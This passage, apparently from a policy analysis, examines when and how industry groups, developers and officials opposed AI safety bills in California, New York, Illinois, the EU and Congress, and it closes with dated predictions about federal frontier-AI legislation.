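| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Chamber of Progress (0.14) | Andreessen Horowitz (0.59), Nancy Pelosi (0.81), OpenAI (0.83) | Perjury penalties, a new agency, most lawsuits before harm | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | CalChamber's coalition (0.05) | Three more associations (0.76 at most) | Audits, 90 percent of the top fine, some incident reports | Newsom signed it |
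| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Unknown | Technology industry, lobbying Hochul (after the June vote) | Ban on releasing dangerous models, 90 percent of the top fine | Hochul signed it on condition of a rewrite |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | TechNet (before the text) | CCIA (0.45 at most) | Little; audits start in 2028 | Pritzker signed it |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2021–2024 | Google (0.33 at most) | Over 150 executives (0.71); France, Germany and Italy (0.84) | Broad risk duties on all foundation models | EU adopted them, with extra duties for the most capable models |
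| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Encode, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports (0.06 at most) | 17 Republican governors (0.92) | Half of the ten years, then the whole ban | Senate removed it 99–1 |

The shares for SB 53 and SB 315 are measured from the day the frontier-safety text appeared. In the federal case, industry wanted the new rule and its opponents were defending state laws, which reversed the usual roles.

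### Which explanations of lateness survive

Reliance on trade associations is the most consistent part of the pattern. Associations objected within weeks in both California fights and in Illinois, while most large developers took no public position under their own names. In the EU, however, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied directly in 2022.

The cases also support a looser version of the claim that a single final decision-maker attracts late opposition. Industry did its most successful lobbying in New York after every vote was over, when Hochul could still demand a rewrite. The EU has no governor, yet three national governments nearly removed the binding rules in the last weeks. Opponents seem to come late wherever a few officials can change a text in private after the public stages have ended. They can still fail, as when two associations asked Pritzker to veto SB 315 and he signed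 it.

Some of the opposition only looked late. With SB 53, SB 315 and the EU's rules, the contested text came long after the original proposal, so opponents who responded to it within days look slow. Secret lobbying, like OpenAI's in Brussels, also makes opposition look later than it was.

Divided attention explains late opposition from individuals better than from companies. Greene voted for the bill without knowing it contained the federal ban, and press coverage probably alerted many founders and professors to SB 1047. Misjudged stakes clearly mattered only in the fight over SB 1047, where startups repeated a false claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

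Low odds of passage were the weakest explanation for late opposition. SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the federal ban all had good prospects from early on, yet late opponents appeared in all three cases. Companies may still have held back on SB 1047 because they expected Newsom to veto it, but settling that would require their internal records.

The idea that opponents react to the supporters' campaign did little better, because it describes supporters better than opponents. The scientists who backed SB 1047 answered Li's article within a day, and some donors to the pro-regulation super PACs gave because Leading the Future had raised so much.

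### Late opposition, strong opposition and weaker laws

Only some kinds of opponents arrive late. It is harder to judge whether lateness makes opposition stronger. A bill that survives its committees becomes more threatening and better known, which attracts richer and more famous opponents, so late opposition can be stronger even if lateness itself adds no strength. Pelosi might have done more damage to SB 1047 in April, when few legislators had committed themselves, than in August.

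Late pressure has had mixed results. It probably contributed to the SB 1047 veto and most likely led New York to drop its ban on releasing dangerous models. It had no visible effect in Illinois. France, Germany and Italy failed to remove the EU's upper tier, although developers got a more flexible way to comply.

The claim that late opposition produces weaker laws has the least support, since much of the weakening followed early objections. CalChamber's coalition sent its requests four days after SB 53's safety text appeared, and legislators adopted much of what it asked for. Legislators dropped SB 1047's perjury clause in August, but the associations had been objecting to it since the spring. An early request for a specific change gives legislators something they can accept without killing the bill. A late opponent in California can ask only for a veto, though New York's rules allow a rewrite.

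The final decision-maker's preferences seem to predict the results better than the timing of the opposition does, though this argument could easily become circular. Hochul's preference is clear because she opened the negotiations with a near copy of SB 53. But Newsom said almost nothing in public about SB 1047 until 12 days before he vetoed it, and a preference inferred from the veto can't be used to explain the veto.

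### What studies of many issues add

Famous fights are not representative of lobbying as a whole. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tried to fix this by choosing issues at random. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be picked, and asked a staff lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This method could include issues that never came near a vote. The sample had 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, involving 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, and the researchers followed each issue for about four years.

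Little changed on most of the issues. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of a side's success, and money predicted success less well. This fits SB 1047 and the federal ban, where the defenders of existing law won even though industry was on a different side each time. It fits the other four cases less well, since each ended with a new law. But any collection of well-known bills will overrepresent those that passed, and opponents in most of those four cases narrowed the change.

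The study covers only Washington, probably undercounts lawsuits and small regulatory matters, and predates both super PACs and the modern AI industry.

Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014) used the same 98 issues in *Partners in Advocacy* to study how lobbyists recruit government officials as allies. The side with more high-level officials won 78 percent of the time, while the side with more money from political action committees won 50 percent. The first figure probably overstates officials' influence, because Mahoney and Baumgartner also found that officials join causes that already look strong. The second covers ordinary committees, which face contribution limits, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of Leading the Future's millions.

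The side officials took also won in the clearest AI cases. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the federal ban, and the Republican leaders of both Illinois chambers co-sponsored SB 315. This supports counting officials as opponents themselves, though lobbying research often treats them as targets. About 40 percent of the advocates in the 98 issues worked for the government.

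The starting point is different in Europe, where most Commission proposals become law and many regulate markets, so business usually loses some ground. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) recorded the positions of 1,043 outside groups and companies on 112 disputed issues from 70 Commission proposals made between 2008 and 2010. They measured whether each decision moved policy closer to what a group wanted than no decision would have. Business did worse than citizen groups, though its results were better when an issue caused little conflict or Parliament had a limited role.

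The rules for general-purpose models fit this well. Companies ended up worse off than they had been with no rules, but they limited the loss. The finding about conflict fits New York, where industry got its rewrite in private talks, but not SB 1047, where investors made the fight as public as they could and got their veto. Schattschneider's account explains the difference, because a side that is losing a quiet fight has little to lose by making it public.

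Dür and colleagues separate success from influence, since a group may get what it wants by luck. Their analysis starts when the Commission publishes a proposal, so it misses anything that business kept off the agenda. The Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal, and a study starting from that proposal would not cover the reasons.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) is one of two studies that deal directly with state AI laws. It draws on a December 2021 survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators, which 129 offices in 44 states answered, and on four case studies of AI rules enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early AI bills won support from both parties partly because neither party was identified with the issue. Over time, lobbying became more coordinated, and agreement on mild measures gave way to disputes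 over stronger rules.

Coordinated lobbying fits what happened in California, where the associations took 33 days to object to SB 1047 but only four to object to SB 53's new text. Growing partisanship fits less well, since the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0. The survey's response rate was only about 2 percent, so legislators with a special interest in AI may dominate the answers, and the case studies include only bills that became law.

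Jacobson and colleagues also found that sponsors used academics, whom both parties trusted, as messengers. Frontier bills suggest that this works only while the academics agree, and they no longer agreed after Li and LeCun spoke against SB 1047.

In the other study, Denford and colleagues found that the success of the 386 state AI bills of 2025 depended on the type of bill. By October 20, states had enacted 44 of 114 bills on "responsible governance", or 38.6 percent, but only 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. They suggested that governance bills mostly set up institutions that few people resist. Frontier bills place duties on companies, so the lower rate is probably the better guide to their chances. It gives a developer more reason to expect a novel AI bill to fail than California's general enactment rate of one bill in three does. But 80 percent of the transparency bills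 were still pending, so their final rate could be much higher.

Denford and colleagues also found fewer failed AI bills in states with strong business sectors, which complicates the view that industry blocks regulation. They think companies help write workable bills. This is also speculation, but Anthropic's part in amending SB 315 is one example.

### Six famous cases

The six cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto of SB 1047, Hochul copied SB 53, and Illinois copied both states. The same associations, nonprofits and developers appear in nearly all the cases. An organization's behavior in 2026 reflects what it learned in 2024, so the later cases don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

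Selection bias is a bigger problem. In a hypothetical example, legislators introduce 100 frontier AI bills. Associations object early to 60 of them and kill 45 of those in committee. Opposition to the other 40 comes late, and 10 of them die. Late opposition occurred in 30 of the 45 surviving bills, or two thirds, compared with 40 percent of all 100 bills. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that late opposition was normal, when early opposition was more common and three times as likely to kill a bill.

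Bills that die this way leave little trace, because a coalition whose letter helped defeat one has no reason to publicize it. Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits, left more than most because Anthropic publicly opposed it.

Recorded positions are also a limited measure of opposition. They leave out private contact, and counting them gives a convenience-store association's signature the same weight as Google's. For many late opponents, the record shows only the date by which they had taken a position. They may have done so earlier, so some shares of late opposition are upper limits.

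A better test would use the method behind the 98 issues. Researchers could take every state bill since 2023 that places safety duties on developers, including those that died, and request the letters on each. They could then record when the first association and the first individual company objected, and compare bills that reached the same stage. State lobbying disclosures would show some of the private contact. If late opposition were still common among the bills that died, selection would not explain the pattern.

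### Three bills before Congress

The pattern can also be tested on unresolved fights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress as of December 4, 2026. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans passed in 2025.

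| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards and power to block |

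The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, or require human oversight of AI research. Most of this would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered the bill's biggest problem. They clearly want strong legislation, and their ranking of the bills reflects that.

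Most of these proposals are starting points for negotiation. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and opponents lose little by waiting until they do.

Supporters and critics of the FRONTIER Act have been on record since the June draft that preceded it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the July version.

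Comments on the June draft seem to have influenced the July bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had criticized the draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, which reposts congressional press releases, Purser called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date after "substantial engagement and feedback". Purser pointed to its narrower preemption and its audit rules. The sponsors had reason to publicize favorable remarks, so this is not a neutral sample of the comments.

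Other groups also favored the bill but wanted more. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed it, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

A separate effort in the Senate shows how quickly the safety groups now react. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By September 14 its outline was public. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws.

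Two days later, safety and consumer groups sent senators a letter asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws (ARI, 2026). The signers included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both sponsors of SB 1047, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senators were disagreeing over how far to go before the letter, so it may not have been the cause.

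All three December bills meet the groups' demand on state laws, but the FRONTIER Act still lacks the binding federal standards that the groups put first. The election probably did more than the letter to move the bills toward the groups' demands.

### Developers who ask for limits

Developers have taken unusually public positions on federal rules. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with about a hundred current and former lab employees who signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes *Pacing the Frontier* as asking the US to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring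 for regulation". By early December, Altman and Brockman had also called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence.

A company's general call for regulation is a weak guide to whether it will support a particular bill. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then supported Illinois's audits in 2026. Its position seems to depend on the bill's text and on whether the alternative is no law or a patchwork of state laws.

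Developers now also write proposals for laws. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that these requirements rely on methods that do not exist yet. NetChoice had made nearly the same complaint about audits in Illinois. The objection is a fair criticism of the timetable but a weak argument against having a law, because a legal duty gives people a reason to develop the methods.

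Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and the draft leaked on October 16. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds but requires a "foreseeable and material" risk. The difference matters because a model that thieves might steal and misuse a year later could pose a material risk without posing an imminent one.

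Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. A company could answer that a narrow power is easier to enact and harder for an administration to abuse. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

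The episode reverses the order that Olson's logic implies, since a firm with a concentrated stake acted first and groups representing a diffuse interest objected afterward. A developer that wants a weaker law can now propose one more favorable to it without formally opposing any bill, so official lists of opponents will probably understate developers' resistance to the next round of bills.

### Predictions that could fail

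Congress has perhaps a one in four chance of enacting binding safety duties for frontier developers by the end of 2027. Only about 1 to 3 percent of bills in recent Congresses became law, the Senate talks have stalled once, and a bill would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. But this summer's incidents, the election and the developers' own requests make a frontier AI bill much more likely to pass than an ordinary one.

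The table applies the pattern to future events. Its odds are rough judgments. "A binding bill" means one that places enforceable safety duties on frontier developers. The next Congress runs from January 2027 to January 2029.

| Prediction | Odds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A national technology trade association criticizes the MONITOR Act in public by January 31, 2027 | 90% | None does |
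| When a binding bill gets its first committee vote in the next Congress, more trade associations than frontier developers formally oppose it | 85% | As many developers as associations oppose it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic ask for changes to that bill, or support it, without asking Congress to reject it | 75% | Either asks for its defeat before the first floor vote |
| If one chamber passes a binding bill, a governor or venture capital firm with no earlier public position then opposes it | 75% | Nobody of either kind appears before the final decision |
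| If the next Congress enacts a binding law, it requires outside audits | 75% | The law leaves audits out |
| If the next Congress enacts a binding law, it overrides some state duties on frontier developers | 60% | All state duties survive |
| No law signed before January 2029 lets a regulator cap how fast models improve | 80% | Such a law takes effect |

Audit requirements are more likely to survive than they were in California in 2025, because the White House has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. A company that already pays an auditor loses little from a law that requires one, and the law would bind its rivals too. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules and growth limits have no similar White House deadline behind them. They could cost developers far more than SB 1047 would have, so the decision rule d × q × L > C implies that opponents will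 fight them even if they are unlikely to pass.

The prediction about state laws is the least certain. It goes against the text of all three current bills, and rests on a guess that Trump or Senate Republicans will demand some preemption in return for their support. Democrats may prefer no federal law to one that preempts state laws, since California, New York and Illinois already have rules.

Two results would most weaken this account. If large developers attack a binding bill under their own names in its first committee, reliance on associations will no longer explain their silence in other cases. If a bill with White House support dies after a campaign by investors who were silent until the first floor vote, then late opposition matters more than the six cases suggest, and officials' preferences matter less.
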